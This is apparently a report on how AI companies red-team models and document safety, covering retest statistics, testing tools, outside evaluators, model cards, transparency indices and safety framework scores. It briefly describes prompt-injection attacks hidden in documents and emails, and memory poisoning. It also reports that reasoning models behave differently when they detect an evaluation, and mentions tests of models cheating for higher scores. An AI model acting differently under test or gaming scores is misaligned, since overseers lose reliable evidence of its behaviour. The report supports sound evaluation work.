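Microsoft does not rate the severity of harmful content. It classifies such content only as in or out of scope for investigation, based on factors such as how detailed the answer is and whether the information is already easy to find. The list of content problems includes encouragement of self-harm, crude language and unfair treatment, and the published scale does not rank one above another. Harmful content is harder to grade than a data leak because people disagree about what counts as harm. In the recruitment feature, a leak of applicants' details could count as critical, while a tendency to mark down women would have no severity rating.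 An engineer with twenty problems to fix before launch will probably start with the ones marked critical.

### Repair, retest and repeatable tests

Microsoft's red team finds problems, and product teams have the job and the resources to fix them. The testers therefore don't have to defend their own repairs, but they also can't make sure a repair happens. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one repair from start to finish. Testers examined a video-processing service and found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a malicious file. The service's engineers updated the component and cut it off from the network. Cutting it off was sensible because it limits the damage if someone finds another flaw in the component.

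A conventional software flaw like this one is easy to retest because the malicious file either still works or doesn't. Language model failures are harder to retest because they may occur only some of the time. Suppose the recruitment feature obeys hidden instructions in 2% of attempts. An engineer adds a filter, repeats the attack ten times and sees no failure. Even if the filter did nothing, ten clean runs would occur about 82% of the time (0.98 to the power of 10). It would take about 150 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. The engineer should also vary the attack, in case the filter recognises only the original wording, and check that the feature still summarises ordinary applications properly. Because repairs can create new problems, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models.

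A repaired failure can also come back months later, when someone changes the model or connects a new source of data. Software engineers usually guard against this by turning each known fault into an automatic test, but Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) says the lessons of red teaming "tend to stay locked inside individual engagement reports". With RAMPART, which Microsoft released as open-source software in May 2026, engineers can write a test that reproduces a red-team finding. The test runs whenever the code changes, and engineers treat a failure like any other bug. For agents, the test can check what the agent wrote, which tools it used and what happened as a result. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that Microsoft had already used RAMPART internally. RAMPART's coverage is most mature for attacks that hide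 instructions in documents, emails and similar material.

RAMPART can run the same test many times and pass the agent if it behaves safely in a set share of runs, which is 80% in Microsoft's example. With 20 runs at that threshold, an agent that fails 10% of the time would pass about 96% of the time, and one that fails 30% of the time would still pass almost a quarter of the time. Passing such an agent might be acceptable if it sorts newsletters, but not if it can send money. Readers therefore need to know the threshold and the number of runs to interpret a pass.

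ASSERT, another open-source tool, starts from a written rule instead of a past failure. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) describes the procedure. A developer supplies a policy, such as requiring the agent to ask before making a payment, and the software generates situations in which the agent might break it. An AI judge scores the agent's behaviour and gives reasons. The developer then adds controls where the agent failed and runs the tests again. ASSERT can find breaches that no red teamer has come across, if someone has written the rule. RAMPART is better suited to keeping a known failure from returning. Microsoft has not said how many of its own red-team findings have become permanent tests in either tool.

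### What the exercise counts measure

Microsoft reports that its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025 and that its testing "increased 1.5x" on the year before. If that means one and a half times as many operations, the earlier figure was roughly 67. The 2025 total is separate from the 100 products in the account by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which took nearly four years to test. The team also took on newer kinds of attack in 2025, such as planting false information in an assistant's memory.

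Google says its Content Adversarial Red Team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025. The team looks for harmful content in text, audio, images and video, and also tests agents. Google describes this work as human-driven, with automated attacks in support. A separate Novel AI Testing team evaluates new kinds of systems, such as advanced agents and assistants that draw on personal data. Google has also built a closed copy of typical online services for testing agents that browse the web, so that tests cannot harm real websites.

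Google reports three and a half times as many exercises as Microsoft reports operations, but these counts don't show which company does more red teaming. Google's number covers one team that specialises in content, while Microsoft's covers a central team that also tests ordinary software security. A Microsoft operation can include several products. Neither company gives the usual length of an exercise or the number of people involved, and these could easily reverse the comparison. If a Google exercise took two people two days and a Microsoft operation took four people three working weeks, Google's total would be 1,400 person-days and Microsoft's 6,000. If the two assumptions were swapped, Google's total would be 21,000 and Microsoft's 400.

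Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about 25 for every red-team operation it ran in 2025. The ratio is rough, because the two periods overlap by only six months and one operation can cover more than one product. Still, most of the reviewed releases cannot have had an operation of their own. Microsoft says that its red team concentrates on new, high-impact technologies and risks. The other products depend on tests by their own teams and on automated measurement, so the initial sorting of cases matters even more.

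### Outside testers and their terms

Companies bring in outside testers partly because no internal team has every kind of expertise and partly because employees may go easy on their own company's product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, argues that outside assessments can add independence and specialist knowledge but do not replace internal testing. It considers them especially useful for highly specialised or classified subjects, where a developer may lack the necessary data.

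Contracted specialists do much of this work. In its latest reporting year, Microsoft used ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and another eight firms and government institutes for subjects such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Google names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its independent evaluators. OpenAI has also recruited individuals. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside red teamers who spoke 45 languages between them, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They had access to the model over several months, at different stages of training and safeguard development, so they could find problems while OpenAI could still change the model.

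Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which it launched in July 2026, has two parts. The first gives money to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the money as unrestricted gifts with no predefined deliverables, so these laboratories do not have to test Microsoft's products. In the second part, which Microsoft is still building, specialists in particular languages, regions or kinds of attack will join the red team's exercises.

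The gifts seem to be small. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports $25,000 for a laboratory at the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 laboratories received that much, the total would be $450,000. Membership of the alliance is not evidence that 18 universities have examined Microsoft's products, though the money may well produce useful research and the lack of conditions protects the researchers' independence.

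Government testers can get access that companies give to few others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests advanced models. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI staff may evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Removing safeguards lets testers see what a model could do if someone got past them, but testers need the safeguards in place to find out how hard that is. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and had run more than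 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Microsoft signed an agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) at the same time. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) sets out the joint work. Microsoft will work with CAISI to develop shared data and more repeatable methods for adversarial testing. With AISI, it will study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations. Google also gives AISI early access to its models. None of these arrangements gives a government institute a stated power to stop a release.

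Outside evaluators can find less when their access is short. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, asked developers how long they had given an outside evaluator continuous access before release, at most. The answers included more than two weeks and more than three weeks. A specialist can run prepared tests in that time, but may struggle to investigate an unexpected result, wait for a fix and test the new version.

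The same survey listed several ways to publish the results. Evaluators could publish freely once the model was released, or only after the company had reviewed and perhaps redacted their findings. The company could also publish the report itself, in some cases after promising in advance to reproduce it in full. OpenAI puts summaries of outside assessments in its system cards and supports assessors who want to publish more, after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Microsoft promises to share what it learns from the government partnerships, but it does not say whether CAISI or AISI can publish without its consent. The university laboratories seem freer to publish, since Microsoft set no deliverables for their research.

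Companies have good reasons for some control over what red-team reports disclose, because a full report could teach others how to repeat an attack before the company has fixed the weakness. But the company that checks a report for confidentiality also has an interest in its conclusions. Readers could judge the report better if they knew which parts the company had removed and whether the evaluator had agreed to the removals.

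Outside testing can also be dangerous, especially when testers give a capable model internet access and turn off its safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles third-party tests, covering how to isolate the model, when to allow internet access, how to monitor the test and when to stop it. Stricter rules would make accidents less likely, but they could keep evaluators from seeing how a model behaves under realistic conditions.

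### What a clean result can establish

Even a test larger than Microsoft's check of 2,000 MAI-Image-2 pictures can easily miss a rare failure. If a product fails seriously once in every 10,000 uses, 5,000 independent, representative probes would find no serious failures about 61% of the time (0.9999 to the power of 5,000). A team would need about 30,000 probes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

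The real odds are often worse. Five thousand rewordings of the same question are not independent, because a model that handles one well will probably handle most of the others well. The calculation also assumes that someone notices any failure that occurs. If an AI judge missed one failure in five, the chance of finding nothing would rise from 61% to 67%. Microsoft's researchers have identified significant weaknesses in common red-team metrics and in the use of one AI system to judge another.

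Good red teamers improve their chances of finding a failure by testing the inputs they expect to cause trouble. Suppose the recruitment feature fails only on CVs with a complicated table. These make up 1% of all CVs, and the feature fails on one in 100 of them, so the overall failure rate is still one in 10,000. A tester who suspects tables and tries 500 such CVs has a 99% chance of finding the problem. If the tester suspects photographs instead, even 5,000 probes, ten times as many, might find nothing.

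A clean result is evidence about the places where the testers looked. If 5,000 independent and representative probes find no failures, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,670. They can't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use this way from targeted probes, though a clean result may still give the team good reason to think that the most obvious weaknesses are gone.

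Deliberate attackers make matters worse because they can keep trying until something works. When Microsoft hosted a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant, more than 800 participants submitted over 200,000 attack prompts. Few internal teams could match that variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will make it do so. They conclude that developers should aim to make attacks difficult, since they cannot make them impossible.

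Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. The models were more likely to comply with harmful requests that seemed hypothetical or without consequences. In such cases a test could make a model look more dangerous than it is in use, and a different model might look safer than it is. More tests of the same kind would not correct either error.

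### Whether findings lead to repairs

Some critics doubt that red teaming changes much. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined industry cases and research and found no agreed definition of red teaming. They accepted that companies might use it effectively in private, but argued that presenting it as a remedy for every risk came close to "security theater", measures that look protective but achieve little.

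Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that a company has to track each problem that red teaming finds, decide how urgent it is, fix it and check that the fix has not caused another. Without these steps, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They also object that testers concentrate on models and neglect the people and systems around them, and that testing starts only after a company has built the product. They want red teams to question a project from the beginning, including whether it needs AI at all.

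Microsoft's records counter part of this criticism. The engineers of the video-processing service made a specific repair after a specific finding, and the MAI-Image teams added detectors when their own tests exposed gaps. The complaint about models applies less to Microsoft than it may to other companies, since its red team regularly attacks whole applications. However, the company largely agrees with its critics about timing. When it introduced RAMPART, it acknowledged that by the time a red team finds a design mistake, the system is mostly complete and the team has to return to the design stage. Clarity, released alongside RAMPART, prompts engineers with questions about their plans before they write any code.

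These examples show that red teaming can lead to repairs and so is not always a performance, but they do not show how often repairs follow. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases and report a repair in only one, the video service. They were writing mainly to teach other testers, so they may have left out repairs to the other products. But those products may also have gone unrepaired, and a company has little reason to publish a case in which it read a serious finding and launched anyway.

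The number of exercises is less useful to know than the share of serious findings a company fixed before release, how long the fixes took, and the share that reappeared on retesting. Microsoft and Google do not include these figures with their exercise counts.

Microsoft publishes figures on problems that people report to its security response centre. Of the 600 or so reports that became full AI cases in 2025, it classified 28% as not a vulnerability and 7.4% as not a safety harm, and it could not reproduce another 4.5%. The remaining 60% or so, about 360 cases, included leaks of information and harmful output. Microsoft does not say how many of those it fixed. In one case reported to the centre, outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no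 evidence of harm to customers and repaired the logging.

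## Published documents: what model cards and safety frameworks disclose

Outsiders cannot attend release reviews or read most red-team reports, so they judge a company's AI largely by the documents it publishes. These include model cards, system cards, frontier safety frameworks, and datasheets that each describe a single dataset. Researchers who have checked these documents found that they disclose much more about what models can do than about how companies made the models or how well the safeguards work.

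### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard document for datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The creators of a dataset fill in a datasheet for the people who may later use it. Two later papers, *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), reprint or summarise many of the questions, which fall into seven groups:

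- Motivation: why the creators made the dataset, whom they worked for and who paid.
- Composition: what each entry represents, how many there are, and whether they are a sample of something larger.
- Collection: how the creators got the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people involved knew about it.
- Preprocessing: how the creators cleaned and labelled the data.
- Uses: what people have already done with the dataset, and whether its make-up limits what they should do next.
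- Distribution: whether anyone outside the organisation will get it.
- Maintenance: who hosts and supports it, and how to reach them.

Suppose the team behind the recruitment feature from the first section wants to train a model on ten years of one company's job applications. To fill in a datasheet honestly, the team would have to disclose that the company hired few women in those years and that nobody told the applicants about this use of their data. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting anything, while they can still change their plans. The questions are not intended as a checklist, and creators may leave out any that do not apply. This flexibility makes sense because the same format has to suit both photographs and film reviews, but it also makes awkward questions easy to skip.

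Mitchell and colleagues did something similar for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which appeared in its final form in 2019. They wanted a short document, a page or two long according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). Its intended readers are developers, regulators and the people who build on the model, as *Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) explains. The card has nine sections:

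| Section | What the developer records | Example for the recruitment feature |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, contact | Version 2, a language model adapted by the product team |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Summaries for hiring managers, but no automatic rejections |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Gender, age, layout of the CV |
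| Metrics | How the developer measures performance | Share of summaries that omit a relevant qualification |
| Evaluation data | The data used for testing | 5,000 applications from three industries |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the spread across groups | Share of applications from women |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rate for women over 50 |
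| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable harms and safeguards | Applicants may not know that software summarises their CV |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know | No tests on CVs in languages other than English |

The results by group are probably the most useful part, because an average can hide a serious problem. If the recruitment model makes mistakes on 5% of CVs overall and 80% of the CVs come from men, the error rate could be 3% for men and 13% for women. A card with only the average would not show the difference.

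System cards came after model cards and also cover the filters, instructions and monitoring around the model. They have no single template, so each developer chooses its own fields, which now differ greatly from those in the original model card.

### From the smile detector to GPT-5

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts that Mitchell and colleagues illustrated their proposal with two cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model had a single task, so its developer could list the main uses and measure the errors for each group of people. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and some of its worst possible failures have little to do with average accuracy.

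*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documents for five leading models. It found the most extensive safety sections in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which covers red teaming by several outside organisations, biological and cybersecurity risks, deception, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic's system card for Claude 4.5 gives the most detail on the system as a whole, including tests of the model as an agent, studies of its inner workings, an investigation of whether it cheats at tasks to get a higher score, and an assessment of its welfare. None of these topics has a counterpart among the nine model card sections proposed in 2019.

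But developers now leave out some of what the first model cards asked for. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI, Google and Amazon no points for disclosing basic facts about their flagship models, such as size, components and architecture. It also gave OpenAI and Anthropic no points for describing the size or make-up of their training data. The smile detector's card described who built the model, how, and for whom it worked badly. A recent system card contains far more about dangerous abilities but much less about how the developer made the model.

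A system card for a general model also gives a customer little information about a particular product built on it. A description of the MAI-Image-2 model alone, for instance, would not cover the extra checks in Bing Image Creator. In 2026, Microsoft began using new templates for applications and platform services to try to fill this gap. The new cards describe how a product behaves, what it can and cannot do, which safety components it has and how Microsoft governs it. They also set out what Microsoft has done and what the customer should do.

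Microsoft published only 20 of these cards between January 2026 and its latest report, though it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features in a year. One card may cover many features, so coverage is probably better than these numbers suggest, but Microsoft does not publish the actual figure. The cards are also written for customers, which for the recruitment feature means the employer, not the applicants.

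### Counting what developers disclose

The largest count, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined 74,970 models on the hosting site Hugging Face as of late 2022. About 43% of them (32,111) had a model card, though those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Software that searched the cards for keywords indicating each section found a training section in 74.3% of them, but a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Of all the models, including those without a card, only about 7% had a limitations section.

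Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were more complete, with 39% having a limitations section and 47% an evaluation section. A keyword search can detect these sections but not assess their quality, and a closer reading was less encouraging. About 89% of the limitations sections in this group contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was not meant for production. Evaluation sections tended to give overall scores without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted. Of the few sections on environmental impact, 85% came straight from software that wrote part of the card automatically.

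A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes each. Downloads then rose moderately compared with similar models, which suggests that people value cards but not that cards lead them to choose better models. Forty minutes is enough to write up a bias test but far too little to run one. This may be why developers describe the training they have to do anyway much more often than they describe their models' limitations.

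The pattern had not changed much by late 2025. Mamirov and colleagues read 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that more than 90% covered architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. The cards were also hard to compare because they had 947 different section names between them, including 97 for usage information.

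Mamirov and colleagues then built software to score the documentation of 50 models, including those of the big laboratories. For each field, the software searches the web, and three language models label the information as detailed, mentioned or absent by majority vote. Safety tests and critical risks together make up 45% of the score. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, but most providers scored below 60%. The biggest disclosure gap was in tests for deception, where the 50 models lost 148 of 200 possible points. They lost 124 of 200 for hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 for child safety.

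Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, so frequent checks are affordable, but three language models can easily make the same mistake. Wan and colleagues tried a similar tool alongside human researchers. For each company, it found relevant material the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed material they had found on eight. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, so experts still had to check everything.

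The Foundation Model Transparency Index relies more on people. Its latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

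The mean score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, all of which sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. The individual indicators are more informative than the totals:

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
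| Terms of use, a log of changes, permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| Security measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Thresholds for acceptable and unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Measurements of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
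| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between its training data and its tests | 0 |

Companies mostly disclose what helps them, such as good capability results, which attract customers, and terms of use, which protect them in court. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. Companies scored lowest on disclosing the make-up of their training data, where they earned 15% of the points on average, and how people use their models, where they earned 25%.

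The mean had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined, but the drop gives only limited support for this because the scoring and the set of companies both changed. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, replaced 55 with new ones and deliberately made several others stricter. They also added low scorers such as xAI. There is some better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of invited companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

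xAI ranks near the top of one scoring study and at the bottom of the other, the index. This is partly because the index devotes 34 indicators to data, computing power and other resources, about which xAI discloses almost nothing. But xAI also got no points in the index for risks or built-in safeguards, the areas the other study weights most heavily. The rest of the gap is probably because the index scored the older Grok 3 and applied a stricter standard for what counts as disclosure. A single transparency score therefore means little unless the reader knows which topics it covers and how much detail earns a point.

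### Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before its card

Anyone who makes such a count assumes that a document exists when people start using the model. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in the *Fortune* article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a model card. A Google DeepMind spokesperson had told them on 2 April that the model had gone through "pre-release testing", including internal development and assurance evaluations, and that a report was "forthcoming". The company did not answer when asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes for testing.

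Google pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial tests. It made similar commitments under the G7's code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn call the missing card an apparent violation of these commitments. Google could reply that none of the passages they quote sets a deadline, but a promise to publish eventually is much less useful, because people most need a safety report in the first weeks, when they are deciding whether and how to use a model.

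Outsiders could not tell whether Google had done all the testing it described or whether the tests were thin or unfinished. Google may well have done it all, in which case the programme worked and only the paperwork was late. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued that companies unable to keep even their basic transparency promises are releasing models too quickly. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and vague.

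### Scoring the safety frameworks

Model cards describe what a company has built and tested, while frontier safety frameworks state what it promises to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They graded each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked the results for consistency.

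Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI was second, at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, Microsoft 18%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. Some of what they looked for may not exist yet. For instance, no company stated how likely a given level of harm would have to be before it became unacceptable, and it is not clear that anyone knows how to calculate this for a new model.

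Governance is different, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades. The governance criteria cover who owns each risk, who decides on a release, who may challenge the decision, who audits the process, what the board oversees, whether staff can raise concerns safely, and what the company reports to outsiders. The companies scored highest on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and 10 of the 12 got at least 50% on it.

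The companies did much worse on independent checks. The median score was zero both for having a senior executive responsible for risk and for having a management risk committee. Only Anthropic described such an executive post in detail. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit, the third of the three lines of defence. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's general internal audit. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, promises annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promises outside reviews about once a year, but these would check only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the procedures reduce risk.

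A company that copied the best commitment on each point from the 12 frameworks would score 54% overall and 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could promise much more than they do. That seems right for governance, but a promise is easier to make if a company is unlikely to have to keep it. Some of the strongest wording comes from companies whose models are well behind the most advanced ones, and these companies may never reach the thresholds at which their safeguards become expensive. SaferAI, which scored the frameworks, also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

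### What scores of public text can miss

A framework can get a low score even if the company's practice is good. Google DeepMind got only 12% for governance, partly because the latest version of its framework replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Yet Google's progress report names the forum that approves model releases. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, because these are formal commitments and because companies that publish more would otherwise have an advantage. This is fair, but it means a company gets no credit for a forum that it describes in another document or keeps private.

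Scores can also overstate what a company does. xAI got 75% for its commitment to disclose risk information to the public, one of the highest scores on that criterion, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Even a promise that a company keeps may not be a good one. A company would still earn most of the points if it defined its capability thresholds very clearly but set them so high that a dangerous model could pass, or if it hired an auditor who knows little about AI.

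If these scores begin to influence investors or regulators, companies will have a reason to write documents that score well. They will also have a reason to keep their commitments vague, since a precise promise creates legal exposure if the company breaks it. Scores could then rise or fall without any change in how companies test and release models. Readers can most safely use the scores to identify missing commitments and ask companies about them. The rankings call for caution, particularly when only a few points separate two companies.

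The scores also go out of date quickly, and the 2025 figures for Anthropic and Microsoft describe documents the companies no longer use. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with one that dropped the promise to pause development unilaterally. Microsoft has since updated its framework to cover loss of control over AI systems.

### The case for disclosure and its limits

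Outsiders know about the Anthropic change because both versions are public, which is one of the better arguments for publishing. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and found that "would" had become "may" in several commitments. Anthropic explained at length why it had changed its policy, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for their weaker wording. Publication didn't prevent any of these changes, but it let critics object to specific sentences.

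Outside pressure also seems to produce some new information. An earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite examined 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft, and found that 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index described their measures, some for the first time in response to questions for the index.

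A company can usually explain what kind of protection it has without giving an attacker much help. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both described their protections against theft in enough detail to earn the point. The objection that disclosure endangers security is strong, however, for the attack details in red-team reports.

Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason for withholding information. A list of training data could help competitors and copyright holders, and Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. IBM earned every point for disclosing data, computing power and other resources, which shows that a company can do so and stay in business. But IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million to build, and the developers of the largest models have far more to protect. They were also the most secretive about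 computing power. Their secrecy may be rational for them, but it leaves buyers and researchers unable to tell whether a problem in the training data affects a model they rely on.

Even a complete model card goes out of date. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely update their documents after they change a model's abilities, training or safeguards. Six of the 13 companies in the index, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, do not explain how they number and retire versions, so a customer may be reading accurate test results for a model the company has already replaced.

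Readers mostly cannot check what a model card claims, and this is its most serious limit. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 68% of test questions correctly. If a fifth of those questions were in the training data and the model had memorised the answers, it answered only 60% of the rest correctly. No company in the index discloses enough about this overlap for readers to make the correction. The problem is worse for safety, where only IBM publishes the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests.

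Publishing every prompt also has a drawback, because developers could then train their models to pass those tests. A company could instead let an outside evaluator test the model and publish the results, but none of the 12 safety frameworks commits the company to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

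## Interviews, fieldwork and surveys: what the people doing the work report

Researchers have asked the people who produce model cards and safety frameworks whether they had enough time and whether anyone acted on their findings, because the documents rarely show this. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 such studies and found broad agreement that the people who now hold dedicated responsible-AI jobs often still lack the training, time and backing to do them well.

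This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the studies used the same method. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, another 28 used surveys, and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. The research therefore mostly records how practitioners describe their work, with very little direct observation of it.

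The research also covers some places much better than others. Deng and colleagues give two figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% in one passage and 38% in another, but the United States ranks first either way. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies concern predictive systems, such as software that scores loan applications, and few of those published before 2025 deal specifically with generative AI. The evidence is thinnest for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, the companies whose safety frameworks attract the most attention. Deng and colleagues call for research inside these companies, where the pace of work may create different problems.

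Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion. They know the field well, but they were partly reviewing their own work, and Microsoft benefits from a finding that companies are improving. Still, the review is critical of the industry, and researchers with no ties to Microsoft have made the same criticisms.

### From volunteers to job titles

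When Metcalf and colleagues studied "ethics owners" in 2019, the job was so new that the people doing it could not agree on what it covered. The researchers interviewed 17 people from well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California, and also used observations from meetings and fieldwork. The ethics owners were unsure whether they belonged with the lawyers, the engineers or the policy staff. They took on whatever the company was not yet doing but could do without much disruption.

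Metcalf and colleagues trace this caution to three common industry beliefs: that talented engineers are the best judges of ethical problems, that technology can solve those problems, and that the market limits what a company can do. Ethics owners were supposed to question these beliefs, but they needed the engineers' cooperation, so they offered checklists and software tools that suited them. One ethics owner said that "ethics ... never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money." Metcalf and colleagues worry that a completed checklist gives the impression that someone has dealt with the ethics. They compare this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which NASA's engineers and managers followed reasonable risk procedures and gradually came to accept warning signs as normal.

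For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most described organisations that acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. Some used that pressure in meetings by asking, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" In several cases a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. A smaller group described better-organised work, with reviews before problems arose, internal boards and a recognised way to take a concern to management.

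Figures from a sample like this are weak evidence about the whole industry. Even if Rakova and colleagues had picked their 26 people at random, the true share of volunteers could be anywhere from about 23% to 61%. They instead used snowball sampling, starting with people they could reach and asking them to recommend others. This is often the only way to find people in a small and secretive occupation, but it tends to produce a group who know one another and see things similarly.

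Later studies describe a more established profession. According to Deng and colleagues, before 2023 developers often discovered bias by chance or started checking for it after an informal chat. Since then, researchers have met specialists with set procedures for fairness testing, which compares how a system treats different groups of people. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

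Part of this change may come from whom the researchers interviewed. Once a company hires a fairness specialist, a researcher will want to talk to that person, who will naturally describe a routine. Vaast (2025), one of the studies in the review, largely avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They too said that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. This makes the trend more credible, though their reports concern attitudes more than results.

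Practitioners' complaints have changed less over time than their job titles. Of the 161 papers, more than 120 report that practitioners lack the necessary expertise, and more than 120 mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other development. Over 100 describe guidelines and tools too abstract for daily use. These counts show how often researchers encounter a problem, not how many companies have it, and researchers are more likely to ask about a problem they have read about.

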